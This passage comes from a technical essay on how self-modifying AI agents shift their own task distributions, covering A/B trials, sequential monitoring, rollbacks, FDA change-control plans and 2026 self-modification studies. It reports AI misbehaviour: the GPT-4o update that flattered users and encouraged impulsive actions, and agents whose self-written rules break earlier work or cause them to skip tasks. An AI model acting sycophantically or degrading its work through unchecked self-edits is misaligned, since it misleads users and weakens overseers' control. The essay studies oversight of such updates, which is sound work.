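4. Keep monitoring after full adoption, preferably with a few randomly chosen users still on A.
5. If a measure passes a preset limit, return everyone to A.

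Assigning users instead of single tasks to A or B gives people time to come to trust B and bring it other work. If each user's tasks depend only on that user's own agent, a long enough trial measures the before-and-after gain, because B's group moves to D(B) while A's group stays at D(A). But if the tasks depend on what most other people use, both groups work under nearly the same conditions, and a 5% trial measures roughly the tested gain again.

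Small trials are also slow. Suppose a company submits 2,000 tasks a week and each version solves about 60% of the tasks it is given. If B gets 5% of the tasks, measuring the gain with a standard error of two points takes more than six weeks, compared with just over a week if the tasks are split evenly.

### Why a small trial can misjudge full adoption

Some reactions appear only once a version is widespread. Rewording messages to get past a new filter takes spammers the same effort whether it guards 5% of inboxes or all of them, but the reward is 20 times larger when it guards them all. Human reviewers can also become overloaded. If B proposes twice as many code changes as A, a 5% trial adds only 5% to the reviewers' work, but full adoption doubles it, and they may start to skim.

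The two versions may also share something that only one of them maintains. Suppose both versions read project notes, but only A writes them, after each task. B has more time for the task because it doesn't write notes. Each version's success rate rises by up to 10 points as the share of recent tasks with notes goes from zero to 100%, and B is 3 points ahead of A at any given share. The table shows the success rates once old notes have gone out of date.

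| B's share of tasks | A's success rate | B's success rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | – | 67% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 62% | 65% | 63.5% |
| 100% | – | 60% | 60% |

Every trial correctly shows that B is 3 points better under that trial's conditions. But full adoption lowers the success rate by 7 points, because nobody writes notes any more.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that sharing data between two algorithms in a trial can reverse which one appears better. In their example, a platform recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. One company satisfies 80% of customers and another only 20%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. With a probability of 4%, the good company's first job goes badly and the poor company's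 goes well, and the algorithm never picks the good company again. In a trial with shared ratings, a second algorithm keeps trying both companies, so the greedy one gets the ratings that correct its mistake without having to experiment itself. It then outperforms the second algorithm, although it would do much worse if each used only its own data.

For the standard algorithms that Li and colleagues analyze, the better algorithm still comes out ahead in a trial with shared data if the other is worse because it experiments too much.

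They also suggest a warning sign to look for as a release expands. If the overall average falls when the apparently better version gets more traffic, that version may actually be worse. The notes example would trigger this warning, but probably late. At a 5% share, the overall rate falls by only 0.35 points. For a drop that small to reach two standard errors, the developer would need about 145,000 tasks from before the trial and as many from during it. At a 50% share, about 1,500 from each period would be enough. The average can also fall for outside reasons, so a drop is grounds for investigation, not an automatic rollback.

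### The size of the interference

Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, where the versions in a trial usually train on the same user data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They analyzed a trial on a large commercial recommender in which a random 25% of countries received a version that promoted recent content. Users in the other countries also watched more of this content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. This suggests that data from the new version changed what the old one recommended. The evidence is only a correlation across countries, and it doesn't show how large the error in the trial's result was.

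The simulation measures the error because it could also run each algorithm alone. It had 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items in each of 100 periods. In the worst cases, sharing data exaggerated the rate at which users chose items by nearly a factor of ten, but the algorithms were deliberately different, and one recommended items at random.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, simulated a more realistic comparison. Two versions of a video recommender gave slightly different weights to the chance that a viewer would finish a video. Si tested four ways to handle the training data, running 100 trials of each with 1.28 million users per trial. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated effect on the share of short videos. The last column shows how often a standard 5% test wrongly found a difference between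 two identical versions.

| Training data during the trial | Error with B at 50% | Error with B at 20% | False differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1.8 | +1.7 | 4% |
| None (models frozen) | +1.1 | +1.3 | 6% |
| Each version's own | −0.3 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Shared but weighted | +0.2 | +0.2 | 45% |

The weights reflect how likely each observation was to come from the version in training. They nearly removed the average error, but made the usual significance test unreliable. With separate data, the test was even less reliable. In the 50% trials, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.1 points, while the estimates varied by about 1.5 points from trial to trial. The formula treats users as independent, but everyone in a group depends on the same trained model, so a chance difference in training affects them all.

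A live advertising test found a larger gap. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, first gave a model all of the traffic for two days, so it trained only on its own data. Its cost per click was later 19.58 in local currency, against 9.73 for a model trained on data shared with a rival. But the test covered one advertiser for three days, and the 95% intervals overlap. A third model, trained only on its own half of the data, had a cost per click of 10.74. Since this was also far below the first model's cost, even without the rival's data, a shortage of data or chance could explain much of the gap.

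Complete separation can itself change the results. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at Snap by running the same version of the recommender in every group. When they kept the share of viewers at 10% and cut the share of creators whose work those viewers could see from 70% to 10%, the time people spent watching new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. Similarly, if B can use only the memory from its own 5% of tasks, the trial tests it with much less memory than it would have after full adoption. Giving A an equally small, separate group makes the comparison fairer, but B may still depend on memory more or less than A does.

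For agents, randomizing whole projects or companies is often better. In the notes example, B's projects would run out of notes while A's kept theirs, so the trial would reveal the 7-point loss. The result would be less precise, however, because 20 projects give less information than thousands of independent users. Switching everyone between A and B each week avoids small groups, but A's notes would still help B the following week.

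### Sequential monitoring

After adoption, the developer wants to notice a problem quickly without raising a false alarm at every run of bad luck. Repeating an ordinary 5% test every day doesn't work, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Wu and colleagues describe an acceptance test that remains valid however often the developer checks the results, and the same method can be used to detect problems after adoption.

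Suppose a failure rate of up to 30% is acceptable. The developer starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 4/3 after each failure and by 6/7 after each success, and raises the alarm if the result reaches 20. At a failure rate of 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1, so the number doesn't grow on average. If the chance of failure never exceeds 30%, the probability that the developer ever raises the alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%.

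If the failure rate is 40% from the start, the alarm sounds after about 135 tasks on average, by which time B has failed about 14 more tasks than the limit allows. A rise to 35% takes about 520 tasks to detect, even with multipliers chosen for that case.

A late shift also takes longer to detect, because the number shrinks while the rate is acceptable. After 500 tasks at the acceptable rate, the number is typically around 0.00002. If the rate then rises to 40%, it takes about 480 tasks just to bring the number back to 1. The developer can reset the number whenever it falls below 1, but this will cause occasional false alarms over a long period.

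An alarm therefore limits how long a measurable problem is likely to last. It can't guarantee that B is safe to adopt, since it sounds only after failures have happened, and one deleted database may do more damage than a hundred failed bug fixes. Its speed also depends on how soon the developer learns the outcome, so a bug that takes three months to surface can't count as evidence until then. Nor does the alarm identify the cause of the failures. People may have given B harder work, on which A would fail even more often.

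### What a rollback restores

A rollback puts A back into the environment B left behind. In the notes example, B was succeeding on 60% of tasks before the rollback. A succeeds on only 57% at first, because there are no recent notes, and returns to 67% only after rebuilding them. A developer who compares the weeks before and after the rollback would probably reinstate B.

Keeping a few users on A doesn't solve this. When B handles 95% of the tasks, A succeeds on 57.5% of its tasks and B on 60.5%, so the comparison still favors B. As in the biased-coin example, a test can favor keeping the current version even when a rollback would help.

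Some changes don't reverse at all. Customers who left may not return, and spammers who have learned a trick can keep using it. Wu and colleagues note that a developer can often restore a saved copy of an agent, but may not recover the resources it has used or the opportunities it has missed. If the developer also saves the agent's memory before adoption and labels everything B writes, a rollback can cover the stored data as well as the code, but not people's habits.

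### Approval of changes to medical software

Medicine has faced the problem of repeated modifications for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which manufacturers could not change without another review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers specify in advance the changes they planned to make and a procedure for checking them. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer would be able to make those changes without asking again.

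The proposal did not specify the checking procedure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show how a reasonable-looking rule can fail. The rule accepts an update if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a small margin worse on the others. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and each update lowers the detection rate by 1.5 points and raises the rate of correctly cleared scans by 0.5. Every update passes, but after five of them the program detects only 79.5% of blockages.

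A program can gradually get worse if each update is slightly worse than the version it is compared with. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where the same can happen with successive drugs. Comparing every update with the original program limits the decline, but allows later updates to undo earlier improvements. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, simple rules for approving updates often led to bio-creep. Policies that controlled the number or proportion of bad approvals over the whole sequence greatly reduced it, and still approved most of the useful updates.

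The Statistical Gödel Machine requires each update to strictly improve a chosen score, which prevents that score from declining. Any property the score doesn't measure can still get slightly worse with every update.

The guarantees of Feng and colleagues assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), allows the distribution to change in response to the software, by up to a known amount per period. Its method learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. It can also abstain and leave the decision to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. If that loss is 0.10 and the permitted margin is 0.02, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most 0.12. Because the bound applies to the average, it would allow a loss of 0.56 in one month after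 eleven months at 0.08. The limit on the shift serves the same purpose as the advance bound, and it too has to come from outside the data.

The method also requires the true outcome for every monitored patient, which is hard to get if the software changes treatment. As with the hospital alarm described earlier, monitoring accuracy would count a correct warning as an error if treatment then prevented the harm. Boeken and colleagues instead propose monitoring the "deployment effect", the average outcome with the system minus the average outcome without it. Like the retraining effect, this requires randomization or further assumptions. Outcomes are also hard to get when diagnosis is slow. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developers check its predictions against diagnoses made up to 30 months later.

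Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve changes to a device in advance by authorizing a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Such a plan sets the test before the manufacturer sees the results, much as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. But testing each update in advance does not establish how doctors and patients will respond to it.

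### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's staff, not the model, made the change, but the case shows that a candidate can pass both stored tests and a live trial and still be wrong to adopt.

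According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results on stored tasks generally looked good, and ratings and usage in a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the new version.

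The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to cause the problem. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

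This was mainly a failure to measure an existing property, not a self-induced shift. The testers noticed something odd before launch, when the new version had had little chance to change how people used ChatGPT. The explanation based on training signals also doesn't require users' behavior to have changed. A larger trial with the same measures would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked the answers. OpenAI's main remedy, adding sycophancy tests to the release process, fits this diagnosis.

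A shift may still have made the harm worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it gave too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person who receives constant validation might return with more personal questions, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but the April update can't have caused that trend, which began well before it.

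Two comparisons would separate these explanations. Scoring both versions for sycophancy on the same stored conversations would measure how much the versions themselves differ. Randomly assigning users to the two versions for several weeks would then show whether the difference grew as users, and ChatGPT's memories of them, adapted to each version.

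## What experiments on self-modifying agents have measured

Six studies from 2026 tested whether agents' changes to their own rules, prompts or skills kept their value on later tasks, and often they didn't. But in all six, the researchers or a recorded dataset determined which tasks came next, so the results mostly show how well modifications work after a shift that the agent didn't cause. In two of the studies, the agent's actions also changed part of its later environment, but the main results don't isolate the effect of that change.

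### Fixing one failure and causing another

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. A program outside the agent's control decides whether to keep each rule. Where possible, it replays up to three past failures and up to two sessions in which the agent did well. It keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 or more on a 0-to-1 scale and no score in any replayed session falls by that much.

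The researchers ran four language models, with and without this system, on four sets of tasks that involved using apps, working at a command line and serving customers. The tasks came in the same order both times. The program used replays to accept or reject about 800 proposed rules. It rejected 383, including 211 that had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A test that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

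The true number of harmful rules could be higher, because testing a rule on only two earlier successes can miss much of the damage. But some of the 211 may be due to chance, because tasks picked for having failed tend to go better on a second try, and tasks picked for having succeeded tend to go worse. Suppose the program tests a rule that has no effect on three failed tasks that the agent solves 20% of the time and two successful ones that it solves 80% of the time. The chance that at least one failure turns into a success and at least one success into a failure is about 18%. In the experiment, 26% of the proposals decided by replay showed this pattern. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

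Agents with the system scored higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The system also cost 72% more to run. The study didn't compare these agents with ones that adopted their rules untested, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from testing.

Rules that pass validation one at a time can still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna on 168 app tasks, the agent with rules scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 lower in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or the extra text may have distracted the model. The later tasks may also have suited the rules less well.

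The decline had a p-value of 0.02, but the researchers had detailed records for five runs, and the chance that at least one would show so strong a trend by luck is about 10%. In another run on the same kind of tasks, the number of active rules grew from 10 to 47 and the advantage remained.

### Gains that shrink when the tasks change

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, used recorded streams of 5,075 prediction markets, 261 security challenges and 503 forecasting questions. One language model solved the tasks while another revised its prompts, skills and tools. To find out whether older versions lose value, the researchers froze some of them and compared each with the version that kept updating, on the same later batches of markets and challenges.

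The frozen versions scored 5.6 points lower on average. They fell further behind as incoming tasks differed more from those that came before the freeze, with a correlation of −0.53 over 74 comparisons.

Time could explain part of this, because the updated version had also had more chances to learn. The researchers therefore compared an early frozen version with a later one on the same markets. The number of updates between the two versions stayed the same, but the early version's extra loss still grew with its extra distance from the incoming tasks (correlations of 0.81 to 0.88). The shift therefore probably had a real effect in prediction markets, which supplied 63 of the 74 comparisons. There is too little evidence to judge whether it had one in security challenges.

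If a frozen version falls behind an updated one but still outperforms the original agent, the gain that justified adopting it has survived. Liu and colleagues also compared evolving agents with the original. One, adapted from the SkillOS system, was 19.6 points more accurate than the original on the second quarter of the prediction markets and 20.7 points less accurate on the last. The share of markets it answered had fallen from 47.2% to 3.5%. In the last quarter, it skipped 248 markets that the original got right.

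The gain on earlier tasks became a loss on later ones. The change in the markets could have caused the loss, but so could the agent's later edits, since it kept rewriting its instructions throughout without a formal acceptance test. On the security challenges, however, another agent went from 2.5 points behind the original to 23 points ahead.

Freezing the agent before the final test removes the effect of later edits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated trading agents on the EvoPathBench benchmark. Each agent updated its skills over five practice episodes, and the researchers then tested a frozen copy on new episodes. Some new episodes resembled the practice ones, while others presented the market information differently or changed the other traders. The table shows how much better each agent did than an unmodified one, on a score based on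 trading returns.

| Method | Tests its own updates | Gain on familiar episodes | Gain on changed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | Yes | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | No | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | Yes | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | No | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | No | +0.25 | −0.09 |

Every method gained less on the changed episodes, and three did worse than the unmodified agent. SkillOpt saves an update only if the new version scores higher on validation tasks. Its updates helped on new episodes of the familiar kind, so luck on the validation tasks doesn't explain why they failed on the changed ones.

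Partway through a series of episodes, the researchers reversed a relationship in the market that the agent had learned. For one later update, SkillBoost compared several candidates on three earlier tasks and one new one. The candidate with the best average gained 5.3 points on the earlier tasks but lost 8.9 on the new one. Another gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost 2.9 on the earlier ones. SkillBoost's acceptance test rejected both because each made one of the four tasks worse. This protected the agent from the first candidate but also blocked a change that suited the new market.

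### Other explanations for a lost gain

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested three ways for an agent to revise itself on task streams that changed every 50 tasks. One of them, Meta-Harness, accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks. After 50 questions about a Formula 1 database, the Meta-Harness agent was 4.5 points less accurate than the original agent on other questions about the same database. Distribution shift can't explain this loss, because the database hadn't changed. The agent may have overfitted its validation tasks, or the loss may be due to chance. Each accuracy figure came from 400 runs, so the difference has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points.

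Considering more candidate updates can make overfitting worse. When Lin and colleagues had a simple updating system propose four candidates at a time instead of one, its gain rose by 0.19 on familiar episodes but fell by 1.46 on changed ones. Stricter acceptance rules raised the share of accepted updates that improved results on unseen episodes from 9.3% to 29.5%, but they did so mainly by accepting fewer updates, and they rejected some that would have helped.

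Later edits can also undo earlier ones. In one stream of the continual-learning study, the agent first had to ask users for missing information. In the next block of tasks, users supplied everything and needless questions counted against the agent. GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt, raised success on the first kind of task by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block. The 13-point loss is too large to blame on measurement error, and it came from rewriting the prompt, since the researchers measured both figures on the same held-out tasks.

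*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its agents started with a workflow built for simple customer-service tasks and rewrote it to handle complex ones. Afterwards, their success rate on the simple tasks was 41.8% with ordinary self-modification and 52.8% with a method that discourages disruptive edits. Both figures were measured after the rewriting, so the 11-point difference between them doesn't show how much an agent forgot. The second method also did better on the complex tasks, 33.4% against 23.9%, so the ordinary method may simply have produced worse workflows. The samples were probably small too. The percentages fit sets of 14, 30 and 24 simple tasks, in which case the whole difference comes from eight tasks.

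Noise is a serious problem in most of this work. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update themselves between tasks with agents that kept their files and history but could not update themselves. With Codex running on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, the updating version scored 3.46 points higher on average over 290 programming, data and service tasks. Without the 50 tasks that used D3, a library for web graphics, it scored 1.68 points lower than the non-updating version. Taken at face value, this means Codex's updates would stop helping if users no longer brought D3 tasks.

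But both numbers could be noise. In four of the study's other comparisons, each on 144 tasks of the same general type, the agent had no learning procedure to switch on, so the two conditions should have produced similar scores. The differences ranged from −3.9 to +7.7 points, though the researchers had also changed the software between some of these runs, which may have added to the differences.

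The trading experiments varied just as much. When Lin and colleagues retested the unmodified agent on the same episodes, its score fell 23.6% of the time. Reversing the order of the same five practice episodes changed SkillOpt's result from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 3.9, and SkillBoost's from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.9. These swings are larger than any average gain in the table, so a single learning history is weak evidence of which method is better.

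Randomness in the test runs doesn't account for every loss. The researchers ran one fixed version of SkillBoost 50 times on a single changed episode, and it did worse than the unmodified agent 48 times. This shows that this version was worse on that episode, but not whether another round of learning would have produced a version with the same weakness.

### Changes that the agent itself causes

In four studies (Tayebati et al., Yu et al., the continual-learning study and *Adaptive Auto-Harness*), the agent's past work affected its own rules, prompts, skills or memory but not the choice of later tasks. For example, the experimenters would not have stopped sending security challenges to an agent that became unreliable, or sent harder ones to an agent that became excellent. The studies therefore measured sensitivity to a shift set by the experimenter.

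EvoPathBench comes closer to a shift that the agent causes. In one of its two kinds of market, prices follow a fixed path. In the other, the agent trades against five simulated traders, and an imbalance between buying and selling moves later prices. A modification that makes the agent trade more therefore changes the prices it trades at.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead an acceptance test. Suppose an agent buys at three points in an episode, and each unit it buys raises later prices by 0.05%. The incumbent, A, buys 2 units each time, so it pays 0.1% extra on its second purchase and 0.2% on its third, an average of 0.1% over all three. The candidate, B, buys 8 units each time and pays an average of 0.4% extra, but it also times its purchases better, which saves 0.25% per unit. If the developer tests B on the prices recorded while A was trading, B appears 0.25%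 better per unit. In use, B pays 0.3% more than A because of its own purchases, so it is 0.05% worse overall.

EvoPathBench avoids this error by letting each agent trade in the market that its own orders create. In the markets that react, the difference between the modified and unmodified agents is therefore a before-and-after gain within the episode. Testing both agents on the unmodified agent's recorded prices would give the tested gain, and the difference between the two gains would be the shift term. But the benchmark's main results combine markets that react with markets that don't, so they can't show how much the reaction matters.

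The reaction is also limited to a single episode. The simulated traders follow fixed rules, and the researchers choose the next episode regardless of how the agent has traded. The benchmark does not model users who learn to trust the agent or rivals who learn to exploit it.

*EvoLink-Bench* lets effects last longer, because the agent's files and conversation history carry over from task to task and some later tasks depend on earlier work. In one sequence, the agent has to clean a dataset and then use it for a forecast. A modification that makes the agent delete more outliers would change the data it later forecasts from. This would be a self-induced shift in the data, even though the researchers fixed the list of tasks.

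The benchmark's closest comparison is between agents that keep their files and history and agents that start every task afresh, both with self-updating switched off. On GPT-6.1 Terra, keeping files and history raised the scores of all five agent systems by 5 to 36 points on tasks that tested the use of facts, preferences and rules. On tasks that tested practical skills, three of the five scores changed by less than half a point.

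These differences mostly measure the value of having any history, because an agent that started afresh also lost the rules that users had given it in earlier conversations. Measuring the shift that a modification causes would require A to continue from the files that B left behind, and B from the files that A left, but none of the benchmark's three conditions does this.

A third design, used in a system called Continual Harness, looks promising. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent controls a body in an environment and alternates between acting and revising itself within one long episode. A modified agent therefore has to deal with situations that its own earlier actions led to. The system's creators compared versions that stopped updating with versions that continued. When Liu and colleagues adapted the system for *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, they ran it on recorded tasks, so the agent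 no longer faced the results of its earlier actions.

None of the six studies let an agent's performance determine which tasks or users came next, which seems to be the main way agents in real use change their own work. Researchers could test this with simulated users who hand over harder tasks after successes and withdraw them after failures. They would run A and B in separate copies of the simulation, then test each agent on the tasks the other attracted. This would give all four scores needed for the tested gain, the before-and-after gain and the gain on the new tasks. The result would depend on how the simulated users respond, and usage data from deployed agents could help make those responses realistic.

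## Whether the shift slows repeated self-improvement

An agent that improves itself can use each improvement to find the next one. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on such a loop, and self-induced shift gives a reason to doubt them:

1. A test shows that a change is an improvement only for the distribution of tasks that the developer tested.
2. A large change to the agent alters that distribution.
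3. The developer can't limit the alteration in advance without deploying the agent or trusting some model of how the world will respond.
4. Each large change must therefore wait for new evidence about the effects of the last one.

This argument is a reconstruction. Part of it comes from Cai and colleagues, who treat a candidate's task distribution as hypothetical before adoption and point out that data collected after adoption can't provide a bound in advance. Wang and colleagues limit their main guarantees to one fixed distribution. Neither group concludes that self-improvement will be slow.

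Even if all the premises are true, developers have to wait only if they want a guarantee. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, although they can't yet build their successors without people. The shift slows repeated self-improvement only if developers choose to wait or the unmeasured effects of one change make later changes less useful.

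### What ten updates can guarantee

Cai and colleagues extend their bound for a single update to a whole sequence. At each step, the agent may adopt a candidate with a certified gain, which is a lower limit on its tested gain on the tasks arriving at that time. The drift is the total variation distance between the task distributions at one step and the next. It includes the agent's own effect and any change from outside. With a probability set by the total error budget,

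final agent's score on the final tasks − first agent's score on the first tasks ≥ sum of certified gains − sum of drifts.

The proof splits the change in score at each step into a tested gain and a shift term. The shift term can lower the score by at most the drift, and adding up the steps cancels the scores of the intermediate agents.

Suppose an agent that solves 60% of its tasks makes ten updates, each with a certified gain of 3 percentage points and followed by a drift of 5 points (a distance of 0.05). The net change is then guaranteed to be at least 30 − 50 = −20 points, so the success rate will be at least 40%.

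The success rate reaches 40% only if, every time, a twentieth of the work moves from tasks the agent always solves to tasks it never solves. If the work moves between tasks the agent solves equally often, the rate ends at 90%. If it moves towards easier tasks, the rate could end at 100%. The same test results and drifts are compatible with all of these outcomes, so they don't imply that performance is likely to fall.

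Knowing a little more about the agent's scores can turn the guaranteed change from negative to positive. If the agent's expected scores on any two tasks never differ by more than 40 points, a drift of 5 points lowers its overall expected score by at most 2 points, and the ten updates are guaranteed to raise it by at least 10 points.

Keeping the tests up to date also doesn't improve the guarantee this sum gives. If all ten tests used the original tasks, the gains would still add up to 30 points and the total shift since then would be at most 50 points, so the guarantee would again be −20. Fresh tasks are still clearly better in practice, because they can expose weaknesses in the work the agent now does. Since the worst-case bound is the same for both policies, it is a poor guide to how fast an agent can really improve.

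The uncertainty doesn't have to keep growing either. Once an agent has been in use for a while, its developer can measure its success rate directly, and then only updates made since that measurement add uncertainty. In the example, each update lowers the guaranteed level by 2 points, so a developer who can tolerate a fall of 6 points could make three updates between measurements instead of waiting after each one.

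### Limits that have nothing to do with the shift

Repeated self-improvement can also stall when the tasks stay the same. An agent that starts at 60% can make at most 13 updates worth 3 points each, because its score can't exceed 100%. The basic acceptance rule of Cai and colleagues stops earlier, because it treats every allowed change on tasks the incumbent handles well as a possible loss. If it allows an average change of 2 points on those tasks and the measurement errors add up to 3 points, it can't approve any update once the agent solves about 95% of its tasks. A rule based on the candidate's measured losses can approve updates beyond that point, but confirming smaller and smaller gains can take more and more testing.

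A shift towards harder tasks can prolong self-improvement. It lowers the success rate, which leaves more room for gains large enough to detect, and it supplies new failures to learn from. With a total drift of 50 points, the limit in the example rises from 13 updates to 30.

Wang and colleagues identify another limit. They consider everything that an agent could come to represent by following its own rule for modifying itself. Learning from a finite sample stays reliable, whatever the fixed distribution, if and only if the flexibility of that whole collection is bounded. In their example, an agent fits curves to data and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever this improves its own measure of success. Each step can look beneficial, but without a cap on complexity the agent may eventually choose among so many curves that it can't use its data to tell good ones from bad ones.

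Progress can also end without a shift in the agent's tasks. Cai and colleagues construct two cases with the same initial agent, the same tests and the same successful first update. The next update brings another gain in one case, but in the other every later update changes nothing. No measurement at the first step could have distinguished the two cases. So if a self-improving agent stops improving, a shift in its tasks isn't necessarily the cause.

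### Work with results that a program can check

For some work, a program can check every result, so the developer doesn't need to rely on an average over past tasks. In formal mathematics, the clearest case, an agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies each step.

Suppose a new version of the agent attracts harder theorems, and its success rate falls from 60% to 30%. Someone who trusted every proof would then accept 70 wrong ones in every 100 instead of 40, but with a checker they would accept none in either case. If the old version also tries every theorem that the new one fails to prove, performance improves on every task, and the developer can make the next update without waiting for evidence about which theorems people will bring.

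The checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. An agent that translates informal requests into formal statements can mistranslate them.

AI research is only partly like this. If an agent rewrites a subroutine to run faster, the developer can time it and compare its outputs with the original's. A new training method is harder to check, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and training a large one is expensive. No program can check whether a research question was worth pursuing. If 80% of the work were checkable and became ten times as fast while the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would become about 3.6 times as fast. Even an unlimited speedup of the checkable part couldn't make it more than five times as fast.

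### Research inside a laboratory

A laboratory that uses an agent to improve its own AI systems may avoid much of the shift. Users don't need to learn to trust the agent, and spammers don't adapt to it. A training run on given data and hardware produces the same result whichever agent proposed it. Self-improvement also requires a narrower set of skills than a public product does. Patel (2026) notes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that Anthropic's internal research doesn't require its models to be good at making animated videos or designing slides.

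This is a strong reply to the claim that large changes must alter the tasks, at least for the kind of research the laboratory measures. It's weaker for general ability, because the laboratory learns little about tasks it never gives the agent.

The tasks inside a laboratory can change too. Anthropic's staff, for example, use Claude for some work they wouldn't otherwise have done. The agent also leaves code, data and experimental results for its successors, and tangled code can slow later research. But a laboratory can record all of its agent's work and rerun much of it, so it can detect such problems sooner than a company whose customers are spread around the world.

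### Improvement in simulation

A developer with a good simulation of the environment could estimate D(B) without deploying B. The simulation would have to include how people respond to each agent, such as which tasks they bring after a success or a failure.

Suppose the simulation predicts every agent's score in its own settled environment to within 1 point. If outside conditions stay the same, ten successive updates with simulated gains of 3 points each then guarantee a total real gain of at least 28 points. Only the errors for the first and last agents affect the total, because each intermediate agent's predicted score is added when the agent is adopted and subtracted when it is replaced.

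Test tasks that the developer collects again at each step don't have this advantage. In a related theorem by Cai and colleagues, a mismatch between the test tasks and the agent's real work can reduce the gain from each update by up to twice the size of the mismatch. With a mismatch of 1 point, ten gains of 3 points would guarantee an expected rise of only about 10 points, before deductions for drift or mistaken adoptions.

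The simulation's main weakness is its accuracy for the last agent, because people build it from the behavior of existing agents and the responses to them, and after ten updates the agent may be quite unlike any of those. If the error is 1 point for the first agent and 15 for the last, the guarantee falls from 28 points to 14. Choosing the candidate with the highest simulated score increases the error, because it favors candidates whose simulated scores are too high. A developer can measure the error by deploying one of the later agents. A good simulation therefore lets an agent make more updates between deployments, but deployments are still necessary.

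### How long each step has to wait

A large developer can collect enough data quickly. With 100,000 completed tasks a day, it could measure the difference between two success rates near 60% to a standard error of 1 percentage point in under three hours.

People take longer to respond, and more data won't speed them up. At the pace of an earlier example, most of the shift takes ten weeks. A developer who waited that long after each large update could make about five a year. A staged release limits the harm in the meantime, but doesn't make people adapt faster.

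However, research can continue during the wait. Suppose each version of an agent does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and the incumbent would need 180 days to develop the next successor. A new version that starts work immediately needs 120 days. If it has to wait 60 days, the incumbent does a third of the work in that time and the new version does the rest in 80 days. The total is 140 days, so the 60-day wait delays the next successor by only 20 days.

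The wait matters more as the loop speeds up. If the same pattern continues, the fifth new version takes 53 days to develop, which is less than the wait. The fourth version then contributes nothing to the fifth, because it's still waiting when the fifth is finished.

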